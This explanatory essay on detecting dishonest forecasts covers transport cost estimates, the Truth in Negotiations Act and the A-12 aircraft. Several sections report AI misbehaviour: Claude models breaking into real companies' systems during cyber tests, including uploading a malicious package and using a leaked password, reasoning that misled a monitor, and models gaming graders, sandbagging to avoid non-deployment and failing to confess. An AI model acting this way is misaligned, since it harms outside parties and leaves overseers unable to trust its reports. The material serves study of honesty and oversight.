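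The ministry can use this method without knowing why past estimates were low, so it can correct for optimism, selection and even habitual lying. But a dishonest promoter who knows that the ministry will add 60 percent can cut the first estimate from $1 billion to $625 million, so that the corrected figure is still $1 billion. The promoter can also argue for comparison projects that had smaller overruns.

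The evidence that the method works is encouraging, but it is reported largely by the method's promoters. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite about a dozen independent evaluations, including one on real construction projects in which the method gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. Andalib and Mills report that Britain's Department for Transport endorsed it in 2020, but note that it has spread widely despite limited research into how and where it applies. Critics cite the Edinburgh tram, which went over a budget that was supposed to have an 80 percent chance of being enough. One overrun is weak evidence against a forecast that should fail one time in five, and according to Flyvbjerg the planners had also gone back to conventional estimates.

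The 2002 paper recommended deterring lies with more transparency and with financial, professional or even criminal penalties for foreseeable errors. Lawsuits over misleading traffic forecasts have since reached courts in Australia and the United States. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the lawsuits sent "shock waves" through the profession, but cite no evidence that forecasts became more accurate. American law also penalises contractors who certify false cost data, but this applies to the facts behind a price, not to an official's hopes for a project.

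The evidence for outside review is somewhat better. Andalib and Mills report that Norwegian projects have cost slightly less than budgeted on average, which researchers attribute partly to quality reviews before the budget is approved. In Sweden, where the government can cancel a project at any of three stages, estimates at the last stage have been close to final costs. Later estimates should be more accurate anyway, and neither result comes from comparing reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. Reviews like these could catch honest mistakes as well as lies, so their success wouldn't show which was more common.

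The clearest sign that a forecast is a lie is a second forecast that the forecaster believed but withheld. Wachs found such cases by asking people, and investigators of the US Navy's cancelled A-12 aircraft found that officials had suppressed forecasts of higher costs. Testers have more ways to look for a withheld forecast when the forecaster is an AI agent.

### Testing whether an AI agent believes its own report

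Suppose an AI agent reports that a program passed all its tests when two failed. It may have misread the results, or read them correctly and misreported them. A tester can show the same results to a fresh copy of the model, which isn't trying to finish the program, and ask whether the program passed. If the copy also gets it wrong, the report was probably an honest error. If the copy identifies the failures, the model could identify them, and the tester has to find out why the agent didn't report them.

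To do this, the tester can stop the agent partway through and question it, change who it thinks will read the answer, or edit the evidence and rerun the agent from that point. If the agent really acts on its stated beliefs, changing a belief should change what it does. Researchers can also try to read the model's internal activity, though this is less reliable.

Anthropic used all of these after its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a fictional target. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of the exercise.

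By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), which added a fourth incident, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. A ministry makes the same mistake when it accepts a planner's word that an estimate was sincere.

### One model that ignored the evidence, and one that misjudged its permission

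In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1 percent of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly, but mostly didn't while pursuing the task.

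The researchers then added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent of runs with or without the added signs. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. This is strong evidence that the belief in a simulation did not drive its behaviour.

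The model may not have been lying. The researchers found no attempt to conceal its actions and no evidence that it knew it was being misleading. Other results made them less sure that it really believed the systems were simulated. The model admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that the answer would stay private, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity sometimes indicated that it registered the systems as real while writing that they were simulated, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased, because it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

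Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour in another case looks much more like an honest error. The model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the attack was authorised. Adding a record that showed the company to be a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against the target, from 69 percent of reruns to 67 percent. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was careless about checking its permission, but its behaviour did depend on whether it believed it had permission.

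Anthropic was investigating its own products, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Still, these tests go well beyond anything available for the 258 transport projects, because nobody can make a planner repeat the original decision with only one fact changed.

### What the diagnosis changes for AI agents

If the fault is biased reasoning, better training may help more than threats of punishment. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of alignment exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the version with more exercises averaged 2.8 and the final model 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final model's training, partly because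 of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

Biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself an AI model. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In another incident, however, the monitor caught Mythos 5 only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. A supervisor should probably check an agent's work both with and without the agent's explanation.

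Supervisors can use a simple form of reference-class forecasting with agents too. If people have checked 100 of an agent's claims to have finished a certain kind of task and found 70 to be true, a supervisor should start by assuming that the next such claim has a 70 percent chance of being true. This works even if nobody knows why the other 30 were false. But new models arrive every few months, so the record is soon out of date. An agent that recognises when someone is checking may also be more truthful during those checks than in its ordinary work.

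### Why innocent errors may be worse

Some people who write about alignment think that innocent errors could be a more serious problem than lying when AI systems do alignment research. A model that doesn't try hard, or that aims more to appear successful than to succeed, will often show this on easy tasks, where people can catch it. But a model that tries hard and isn't good enough may fail only on the hardest problems, with wrong answers that look right both to people and to the model itself.

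The tests described above support this worry, because they all look for a gap between what a model says and what it believes, or between what it believes and what it does. A model that is sincerely wrong has no such gap. A fresh copy of it would make the same mistake, and the model would give the same wrong answer in private.

A capable liar could still be more dangerous in one respect, because it can aim its false claims at whatever its supervisor fails to check. Honest errors aren't targeted this way, but a supervisor can select for them by accident. Suppose someone asks 20 agents to solve the same research problem and keeps the most impressive answer. If that person can't tell a real breakthrough from a subtle mistake, they may well pick the mistake that looks best, much as the lowest of five honest bids tends to come from a firm that underestimated its costs.

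## The Truth in Negotiations Act, 1962 to 2026: certified disclosure by the seller

In 1962, the US Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act, which let federal negotiators demand useful facts that a seller might be keeping to itself and make the seller sign a statement that they were true. Competing bids normally give officials some idea of what a radar or a missile should cost. When only one company can make the item, the best evidence is in that company's files, so the Act makes the company disclose that evidence before the two sides agree on a price.

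### What the seller has to disclose

In defence contracting, the Act applies when officials expect only one bid and a price above a threshold, which rose to $10 million in July 2026. It also covers many subcontractors. It exempts commercial products and contracts whose prices are set by law or regulation, and officials can waive it in exceptional cases.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines cost or pricing data as all facts that "a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect price negotiations significantly". The company must certify that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the data are accurate, complete and current. A company that gives only true figures can therefore still break the law by leaving out an inconvenient one or using an outdated one.

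The definition excludes judgements but includes the facts behind them. If a company expects its welders to work 10 percent faster by the end of a contract, that is a judgement, and the company isn't liable if it proves wrong. But the company has to disclose the hours its welders spent on the last batch, because those are facts. An auditor only has to show that a significant fact existed and that the company didn't disclose it. This avoids the problem Flyvbjerg and colleagues faced with transport forecasts, where nobody could establish what the forecasters really believed. A company can still disclose every fact and argue for a pessimistic forecast, so officials need enough expertise to challenge it.

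### How a price reduction works

Suppose a company is the only maker of a certain radar. Its proposal to the government includes $5 million for antennas, based on a supplier's quote. A month before the two sides agree on a price, another supplier offers the same antennas for $4 million. The company puts the offer in its purchasing files, doesn't tell the government, and certifies its data. Two years later, an auditor finds the dated offer in those files.

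If the negotiators would have used the lower quote, the government has overpaid by $1.32 million:

| | Price as agreed | Price with the lower quote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antennas | $5.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Other direct costs | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Overhead (20% of direct costs) | $2.00 million | $1.80 million |
| Profit (10% of all costs) | $1.20 million | $1.08 million |
| Total | $13.20 million | $11.88 million |

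The overpayment is larger than the $1 million gap between the quotes because the company also charged overhead and profit on the extra million. The government can cut the price by the overpayment and charge interest.

The company should have disclosed the lower figure even if it distrusted the cheaper supplier and never meant to buy from it. Its distrust could have been a good reason to argue for the higher figure.

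### Why the signature means something

The certificate is informative because the company keeps records, the government has a right to examine them, and a company that certifies defective data has to repay the overcharge and may be liable for fraud. Without these checks and penalties, a company hiding a cheap quote could sign as easily as an honest one.

Repayment alone would not be enough. If the radar company has a one in four chance of being caught, hiding the quote still earns it an average of $990,000, ignoring interest. Hiding it would stop being profitable on average only if getting caught cost at least four times the overcharge. Penalties for fraud, mainly under the False Claims Act, can raise the cost well above repayment. These penalties depend on records and audits, since an auditor can't find a quote that a supplier gave by telephone and nobody wrote down.

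For example, Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence missile, agreed in October 2024 to pay more than $950 million to settle several investigations. Much of that sum concerned bribes to a Qatari official and breaches of export rules. According to *Raytheon Agrees to Pay Over $950 Million in Connection with Defective Pricing*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, $574.7 million was for overcharging. This included a criminal penalty of about $147 million and a $428 million civil settlement, which covered some double billing as well as defective pricing.

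Raytheon admitted that its employees gave the government false information while negotiating two contracts, one for Patriot missiles and one to run a radar station, and that the government overpaid by $111.2 million as a result. The civil settlement covered false certified data on many contracts between 2009 and 2020. Government auditors found signs of the misconduct during a routine check under the Act and passed them to investigators. A former employee also sued on the government's behalf and received $4.2 million.

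The case shows that the government can catch a large contractor under the Act, but that it can take a long time. Some of the false data was 15 years old when the case settled. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* says that before March 2022 Raytheon had been "unreasonably slow" to hand over documents, a delay that shows why an audit right is less effective when the company under investigation holds the files.

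It's also unclear whether the penalty was large enough to deter others. For the two contracts in the criminal case, repayment and the criminal penalty together came to about 2.3 times the overcharge. At that rate, a company that cared only about money would expect to gain from cheating if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 43 percent. Raytheon's full punishment was heavier, because some of the civil settlement probably related to the same contracts, and the company had to accept an outside monitor for three years and risk a ban from federal work.

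### TransDigm and the purchases the Act did not cover

TransDigm, which makes specialised aircraft parts, earned very high profits without breaking the Act. In the DoD Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019), auditors compared the prices of 47 parts with what they had cost the company. They treated any profit above 15 percent as excessive, and TransDigm exceeded this on 46 parts. The highest profit was 4,451 percent, at which a part that cost the company $100 would sell for about $4,550. The government paid $26.2 million for the 46 parts, about 2.6 times what the auditors considered reasonable.

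The 15 percent limit is debatable. All the contracts had fixed prices, so TransDigm bore the risk of unexpected costs and could argue that it deserved more than 15 percent. But no ordinary risk would justify the highest figures.

The Act's threshold was then $750,000, and 45 of the 47 contracts whose pricing the auditors reviewed were below it. Contracting officers asked for cost data in 16 cases, and TransDigm refused in all but one, where the Act required it to comply. That contract was also the only one with a profit the auditors accepted, at 11 percent, but a single contract can't prove that disclosure lowered the price.

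There is better evidence that the officers' other methods failed. They compared prices with earlier prices that were already inflated. They sometimes invited other bids, but the rival bidders planned to buy the parts from TransDigm and resell them. At least five officers said they needed the parts so urgently that they had to pay what TransDigm asked. Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) pointed out that both the company and the officers had fully complied with the Act. TransDigm later repaid the full $16.1 million in excess profit, according to Inside Defense.

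A second audit had similar results. Officials from the DoD Inspector General told Congress that TransDigm had earned excess profit on 105 of 107 parts and withheld cost data in 25 of the 27 cases where officers asked for it. *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* found that more than 95 percent of TransDigm's defence contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 were below the threshold. The Pentagon usually bought the parts in small quantities, which kept the contract values low.

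### How Congress narrowed the Act

Congress has nevertheless raised the threshold well beyond inflation. It went from $750,000 to $2 million in July 2018, a change pitched as a way to "reduce administrative burdens" (The Intercept, 2019). An inflation adjustment raised it to $2.5 million in October 2025, and it is $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. Contracts signed before then keep the older threshold, so both will be in use for years.

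Most of the TransDigm purchases would have been exempt under any of these thresholds, since 32 of the 47 contracts were worth less than $150,000. The latest increase affects single-seller contracts worth between $2.5 million and $10 million. Inside Government Contracts (2026) notes that officers can still ask these sellers for uncertified data, but TransDigm's refusals suggest that a seller without competitors may say no. The officer then has to refer the matter to the head of the contracting office, who decides whether to buy anyway. According to the DoD's *Price, Cost and Finance*, the Pentagon also reports to Congress each year on refusals that still ended in a contract. This gives a seller some reason to cooperate, though far less than a legal duty would.

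The law that raised the threshold also exempted "nontraditional" defence contractors from certified disclosure, whatever the size of the contract. The Pentagon can override the exemption only if a senior official approves and notifies Congress. Haynes Boone explains that a company counts as nontraditional if it has had no contract subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards for at least a year. A company doesn't have to be new to defence work or have competitors to qualify, so the only maker of an essential part could be exempt. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reports that the same law doubled the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. That will probably let more companies qualify as nontraditional.

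For the largest contracts, the Pentagon has relaxed what sellers must disclose. "TINA Lite" (after the Act's initials) began as a pilot scheme for contract actions above $50 million, and Congress has now made it permanent. It lets contracting officers accept a tailored set of data based on what similar products cost the contractor. The Pentagon's guide, released on July 8, 2026, describes the scheme as a tailored approach, not a waiver (summarised in Edwards (2026), *DOW Releases TINA Lite Policy & Implementation Guide*).

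Past costs are much better evidence than the past prices that misled TransDigm's buyers, because auditors can check costs against the company's books. But past costs are always out of date. In the radar example, the cost of the previous batch would not reflect last month's cheaper antenna quote, and the company could withhold that quote unless the officer asked for recent quotes as well.

### The case for asking less

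Supporters of these changes argue that disclosure is expensive and keeps companies out of defence work. *Chapter Introduction*, official guidance to contracting officers on pricing data, warned long ago that needless requests for data make proposals more expensive to prepare and slow purchases. The cost is also a larger share of a small contract. If a company spends $200,000 to assemble and certify its data, that is 8 percent of a $2.5 million contract but 2 percent of a $10 million one.

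A company that sells mainly to ordinary customers may have to change its accounting system for one buyer. *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials asked industry in a letter of July 31, 2026, how to lower these costs and attract more commercial suppliers. Contractors stand to gain from this argument. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Increases the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act (TINA) Threshold* says that industry had lobbied for a higher threshold for years and would have preferred one above $10 million.

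The argument is still serious, because the Act exists to make up for a lack of competition. If its paperwork discourages a second company from making the radar, the Act helps to preserve that lack. It is hard to measure how often this happens, since a company that decides not to bid usually leaves no record of its reasons. The argument is much weaker for something like a spare part that only one company can make, because relieving that company of paperwork won't produce a rival.

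The Pentagon seems unsure how much cost information it can safely do without. On August 18, 2026, seven weeks after the higher threshold took effect, its deputy secretary issued a memo, *Supplier Cost and Pricing Transparency* (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War.) The memo requires officers to have actual cost information for purchases of $10 million or more, except for off-the-shelf commercial goods, whether or not the law requires a certificate. This partly reverses the effect of the exemptions on large purchases, but does not cover purchases between $2.5 million and $10 million.

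The memo also proposes collecting costs automatically from contractors' financial systems. That could make disclosure cheaper and selective reporting harder, though companies would still decide how to record their costs. Contractors still owe the Pentagon thousands of overdue cost reports, according to the memo.

Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026) reports that in September the department moved to replace its special cost accounting standards with ordinary commercial accounting. Commercial accounts mostly show how a company is doing as a whole, while the government's standards cover how a company assigns costs to particular contracts. Auditors need records of those contract costs to test a certificate, so the change could save companies money but make their certificates harder to check.

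### Training AI models to confess

AI developers have begun experimenting with required disclosure too. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its main answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

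A separate AI judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming task can admit it, earn a reward for honesty, and keep the reward it got by cheating. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. OpenAI tries to let the model confess without losing any reward, whereas a seller under the Act can lose money by being honest. Disclosing the cheaper antenna quote would cost the radar company up to $1.32 million, so the law has to make concealing it cost even more.

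In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all answers, including those where the model had nothing to confess, so it can understate how often the method fails. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, often because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore little help with the sincere errors that some alignment researchers fear most.

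Barak and colleagues use an example to argue that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers won't necessarily learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of getting a fake solution past the judge. Training will then favour the fake solution. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but a true one is easy to support because the model can point to where it cheated. As long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, a true confession earns the higher reward.

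OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at catching it. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence for the theory on a task where a quick look at a sentence can confirm the confession, but weaker evidence for a long research project, where even a truthful admission might be hard to verify.

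In the January follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model much more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure, as it often had before. They also gave an AI monitor confessions in place of the model's written reasoning, or alongside it. The confessions helped in some tests, but in many the monitor did better with the reasoning. Those tests mostly checked whether a hint had influenced the model's answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

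Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still omit what nobody thought to ask about. The Act makes the seller responsible for completeness, so the radar company has to disclose the cheaper quote even if nobody asks about antennas. The model's list of unstated instructions is meant to achieve the same completeness, but it depends on the model identifying the instruction it broke.

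### Records and audits without repayment or liability

Supervisors of AI agents have better records than contract auditors. Raytheon kept its own files and could delay handing them over, whereas an AI agent normally works on computers that someone else controls and that can log every command it runs. If an agent reports that it ran all the tests, a supervisor can check the log. The log won't show reasoning that the model never wrote down. Barak and colleagues think a confession might reveal some of this reasoning, because the model can draw on its earlier internal activity while it writes, but a supervisor would have no simple way to check that part.

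Audits are possible but less developed. During training, the judge examines each confession without knowing the right answer, so developers could use the method on all their training tasks, not just on special honesty tests. The expense that persuaded Congress to exempt small contracts matters much less here because a confession needs only some extra computing. Once the model is in use, though, someone has to check the confessions from a sample of finished tasks against the logs. OpenAI's published results come from its own tests of its model. That is reasonable for a developer supervising its model, but a customer who relies on the confessions is trusting the seller's own audit.

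Confessions have no counterpart to repayment or fraud liability. A false confession can lower the model's reward during training, but the model faces no fine once it is in use. OpenAI also deliberately lets the model keep any reward it gained by cheating. Taking that reward away after an honest confession would teach the model to hide its cheating, so copying this part of the Act would probably do harm. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 are consistent with this, since the model admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer would stay private.

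However, the promise that a confession will not have bad consequences for the model may be hard to keep. Developers want confessions partly so that they can find and train away bad behaviour. A model with the goal of preserving that behaviour, or of avoiding restrictions on its use, would have a reason to conceal the behaviour even if the confession never affected its reward.

One of the tests that Barak and colleagues ran comes close to this situation. They told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. This was the one test they singled out where training appeared to make the confessions worse. Most of the failures they read were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. An auditor can correct a contract price without knowing why a figure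 was wrong, but a developer who wants to know what a model can do has to know whether it was unable to answer or chose not to.

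## The Navy's A-12 aircraft, 1988 to 1991: progress data from the contractor's own books

Certified cost data help officials agree on a price, but they don't show how the work goes once it starts. For large, risky development contracts, the Pentagon has relied since 1967 on records that contractors keep to manage their own work. Abba (2026) explains in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that officials check whether a contractor's existing record-keeping system meets certain standards, without dictating its design, and then use the data it produces.

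In the spring of 1990 such records showed that the A-12, a stealth bomber that two companies were developing for the Navy's aircraft carriers, would probably cost at least $1 billion more than its contract allowed. Several senior officials had heard this figure, but Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney still gave Congress a favourable report on the programme that April.

### Earned value and the forecast

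Spending figures alone reveal little about progress. A contractor that planned to spend $100 million by June, and has spent it, may be exactly on plan or may have done half the work. Earned value management therefore compares three numbers:

- planned value, the budget for the work that should be finished by now;
- earned value, the budget for the work that is actually finished;
- actual cost, what the finished work cost.

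Two ratios and a forecast follow from them:

- cost index = earned value ÷ actual cost
- schedule index = earned value ÷ planned value
- forecast of final cost = total budget ÷ cost index

Suppose a project has a total budget of 1,000. By now it should have finished work worth 100, but it has finished work worth 80 and spent 100. Both indices are 0.8, and the forecast total cost is 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250. Someone who compared only the plan with the spending would see 100 against 100 and conclude that the project was on track.

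This forecast assumes the remaining work will go as efficiently as the work so far. Late projects often need extra money to catch up, so analysts sometimes divide the budget for the remaining work by the product of the two indices. In the example, that gives 100 + 920 ÷ 0.64, or about 1,538.

The schedule index is most useful early in a project. Once all the planned work is finished, earned value equals planned value, so the index is 1 even if the project is three years late.

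### What the A-12's records showed

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 and build eight aircraft for flight tests. The first was to fly in June 1990. The contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The Navy and the companies would share any overrun up to the ceiling, and the companies would pay for everything above it.

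Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, gives the figures for April 1990:

| | $ millions |
| --- | --- |
| Planned value | 2,080 |
| Earned value | 1,491 |
| Actual cost | 1,950 |
| Total budget | 4,046 |
| Contractors' forecast of final cost | 4,400 |
| Forecast from the cost index | 5,292 |

The cost index was 0.76 and the schedule index was 0.72. The simplest forecast was already about $500 million above the ceiling, and the forecast using both indices was $6.6 billion.

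The contractors' forecast was hard to reconcile with their own records. They had overspent by $459 million on the work finished so far but predicted a final overrun of only $354 million. To recover the $105 million difference, they would have had to get $1.04 worth of planned work out of every remaining dollar, after getting 76 cents' worth until then. The A-12 was 37 percent complete, and Christensen notes that defence contractors very rarely recover from an overrun once a project is more than 20 percent complete.

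### Who knew, and what they passed on

The A-12 was so secret that many people who would normally have seen these figures could not. Aviation Week (1990) reported that one routine report to Navy headquarters was missing because the software that produced it ran on a computer in a building without security clearance. Abba's office, which reviewed large contracts for the Pentagon's leaders, had no access either.

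The Navy's cost analyst, who did have access, noted in a July 1989 footnote that one version of the cost index put the final cost about $200 million above the ceiling. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the programme manager knew that the analyst's forecast from the ordinary cost index was the lowest she could provide, but chose a lower one and reported it to superiors as the most likely outcome.

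Later that year, the staff of the Pentagon's Comptroller projected a one-year delay and a cost $500 million above the ceiling. They withdrew the draft containing this projection after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

Abba's supervisor, Gaylord Christle, finally gained access in March 1990, during a review Cheney had ordered of four aircraft programmes. Christle compared the A-12's figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage, a method similar to reference-class forecasting. Within a day or two, he projected a cost at least $1 billion above the ceiling.

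Betti thought Christle "very knowledgeable" but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, and asked the companies for their view. General Dynamics said costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. McDonnell Douglas said costs would stay below the ceiling. Betti sent these views to Cheney but left out Christle's estimate, which Cheney had heard only in passing at briefings. The Department of Defense Inspector General thought Betti should have insisted that the Navy or the companies show what was wrong with Christle's analysis.

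On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies announced that the first flight would be late, that development costs would exceed the contract ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into how this had happened. In a November 1990 report, Beach blamed the companies for not reporting the projected increase, the programme manager for poor judgement, and two of the manager's superiors for inadequate oversight and for failing to inform the Navy's acquisition chief. Abba adds that one admiral withheld the bad news so it would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

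That admiral's conduct is close to strategic misrepresentation, but the programme manager's is harder to classify. The Secretary of the Navy treated the manager's conduct as an isolated failure of judgement and left him on the promotion list, but Beach saw an "abiding cultural problem" in all the military services. In *EAC Evaluation Methods*, Christensen and Templin (2002) interpret this as meaning that programme managers don't always tolerate an accurate forecast when it could threaten their funding.

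### Cancellation and 23 years in court

Betti resigned in December 1990, and the Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991. Cheney complained that nobody could say exactly how much more the aircraft would cost, though there were plenty of estimates. According to GAO's *Naval Aviation*, the companies' estimate had reached $5.4 billion and the Navy's $7.5 billion. The Pentagon's independent cost group put the total at $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs. The aircraft was never finished, so nobody can check these figures, but they suggest that Christle's projection was, if anything, too low.

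The companies had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, and the Navy demanded about half of that back. The companies sued, arguing among other things that the government knew how to build stealth aircraft from earlier secret programmes and had failed to tell them. Here the agent accused the principal of withholding information, the reverse of the usual problem. The courts could not examine the claim without exposing military secrets, so in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) the U.S. Supreme Court left each side with the money it already had. The companies settled the last of the dispute in 2014 by providing aircraft and services worth $400 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running "A-12" Litigation*.

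### Did the data fail?

Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the nature and extent of the problems if people had operated them properly. Abba says more bluntly that the companies' systems were excellent, that the analysts read the trends correctly, and that "nobody in management relied on the reports".

Some of the people behind this verdict had a stake in it. Christle served on Beach's team and drafted its recommendations on cost control. Abba worked for Christle and later testified for the government against the companies. The Inspector General did not test the data and relied on Navy reviews that had approved both companies' systems a few months before the crisis. But the companies' spending supports the verdict. By the time of the cancellation, they had spent four-fifths of the ceiling price without flying an A-12.

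The companies' forecasts were much less reliable than their records. Government auditors later reported, as a potential irregularity, that McDonnell Douglas had prepared two forecasts that put costs above the ceiling but had not used them in its payment requests. The first was dated April 5, eight days before the company assured Betti that costs would stay below the ceiling. A forecast above the ceiling would have reduced the companies' monthly payments, and the auditors calculated that the government had overpaid them by $227 million. The Navy says it later recovered the money by withholding payments.

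The earned value records, which the companies needed to run the project, contained a fair warning, but the forecast, which affected how much they were paid, did not.

Even accurate earned value data measure only how much of the planned work is finished, not whether the product will be good. A part that is finished but too heavy can still earn its full budgeted value. The A-12 was heavier than its contract allowed, and the government's forecasts in late 1990 were based on the assumption that the Navy would accept the extra weight.

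### How far to trust the cost index

Christle could project the A-12's final cost with some confidence because of a pattern in earlier contracts. Christensen and Heise studied 155 defence contracts and found that once a contract was 20 percent complete, its cumulative cost index stayed within a range of less than 0.20. Analysts usually take this to mean that the index will end within 0.10 of its value at that point.

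That doesn't quite follow. An index that fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.77 would stay within a range of 0.20, but the forecast for a $1 billion project would rise from $1.05 billion to $1.30 billion.

Christensen and Templin tested the rule again on 240 contracts, which they divided according to whether they ran before or after the end of 1991, about a year after the A-12's cancellation:

| Contracts | Number | Average cost index at 20% complete | Average final cost index | Average size of change |
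| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished before the end of 1991 | 147 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.085 |
| Under way at the end of 1991 | 41 | 0.990 | 0.896 | 0.117 |
| Started after 1991 | 52 | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.067 |

The average change was below 0.10 in the first and last groups, but many individual contracts must have changed by more than that. In the middle group, even the average change exceeded the rule's 0.10 limit. This may be partly because a long contract is more likely than a short one to be under way on any given date, and long contracts have more time to go wrong.

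The test may also make the rule look better than it is. It left out contracts that never got near completion, including the A-12, and it treated the last report after the 80 percent point as final, so it could miss problems at the very end.

Christensen and Templin suggest that the shock of the A-12 improved cost control, because overruns in the last group barely grew after the 20 percent point. But final overruns were not significantly smaller than before. The later contracts started with a worse index and ended with a slightly better one, so contractors may simply have admitted overruns earlier. That would still help a buyer, who would learn of them while there was time to act. The last group probably also contains fewer long contracts, because the researchers could include only contracts that were nearly finished when they collected the data.

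The cost index is therefore better as an alarm than as a precise forecast. After the A-12, the Pentagon began to use it this way, requiring an explanation whenever a contractor's forecast is lower than the one from the index. Low forecasts still occur, and GAO (2024) found that the builder of the Navy's Columbia-class submarines expected a smaller overrun than GAO did. It recommended that the Navy have the builder revise its cost estimate to reflect likely performance.

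### How contractors can flatter the figures

A contractor can make earned value data look better without falsifying an invoice. One way is front-loading, which means assigning too much of the budget to early work. Suppose a project has a budget of 1,000 but will cost 1,200, with 600 spent on each half of the work. If each half has a budget of 500, the first half earns 500 and costs 600, and the index correctly forecasts a total of 1,200. If the contractor instead assigns 600 to the first half and 400 to the second, the first half earns 600 and still costs 600. The index is then 1.0, and the overrun doesn't show up until the second half.

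Another weakness is that somebody has to judge how much of an unfinished task is complete. If a software module has a budget of 100 and has cost 60 so far, a manager who calls it 60 percent complete reports a cost index of 1.0. If it is really 40 percent complete, the index should be 0.67. Officials can limit such errors by splitting the work into short tasks and giving no credit for a task until it is finished. Large projects can have more than 100,000 of these tasks.

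Contractors and officials can also reset the baseline, the plan they measure progress against. This is sometimes reasonable, because nobody can manage work against a plan that has become impossible. But if the new plan sets earned value equal to the money already spent, the cost index returns to 1.0 and no longer shows the past overrun. In 1990 the Navy moved the deadline for the A-12's first flight from June 1990 to December 1991, partly to protect its right to cancel the contract. Against the new date, the aircraft was no longer late. Officials need to keep the original plan as well as the current one to see a project's full overruns and delays.

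The Pentagon's current reporting rules address some of these weaknesses. Under the *IPMDAR Implementation and Tailoring Guide* (2021), contractors give best-case, worst-case and most likely forecasts. They also submit the schedule in their own scheduling software's format, and a manager signs to confirm that the company uses the reported information to run the programme. This makes it harder for a company to keep separate figures for itself and the government.

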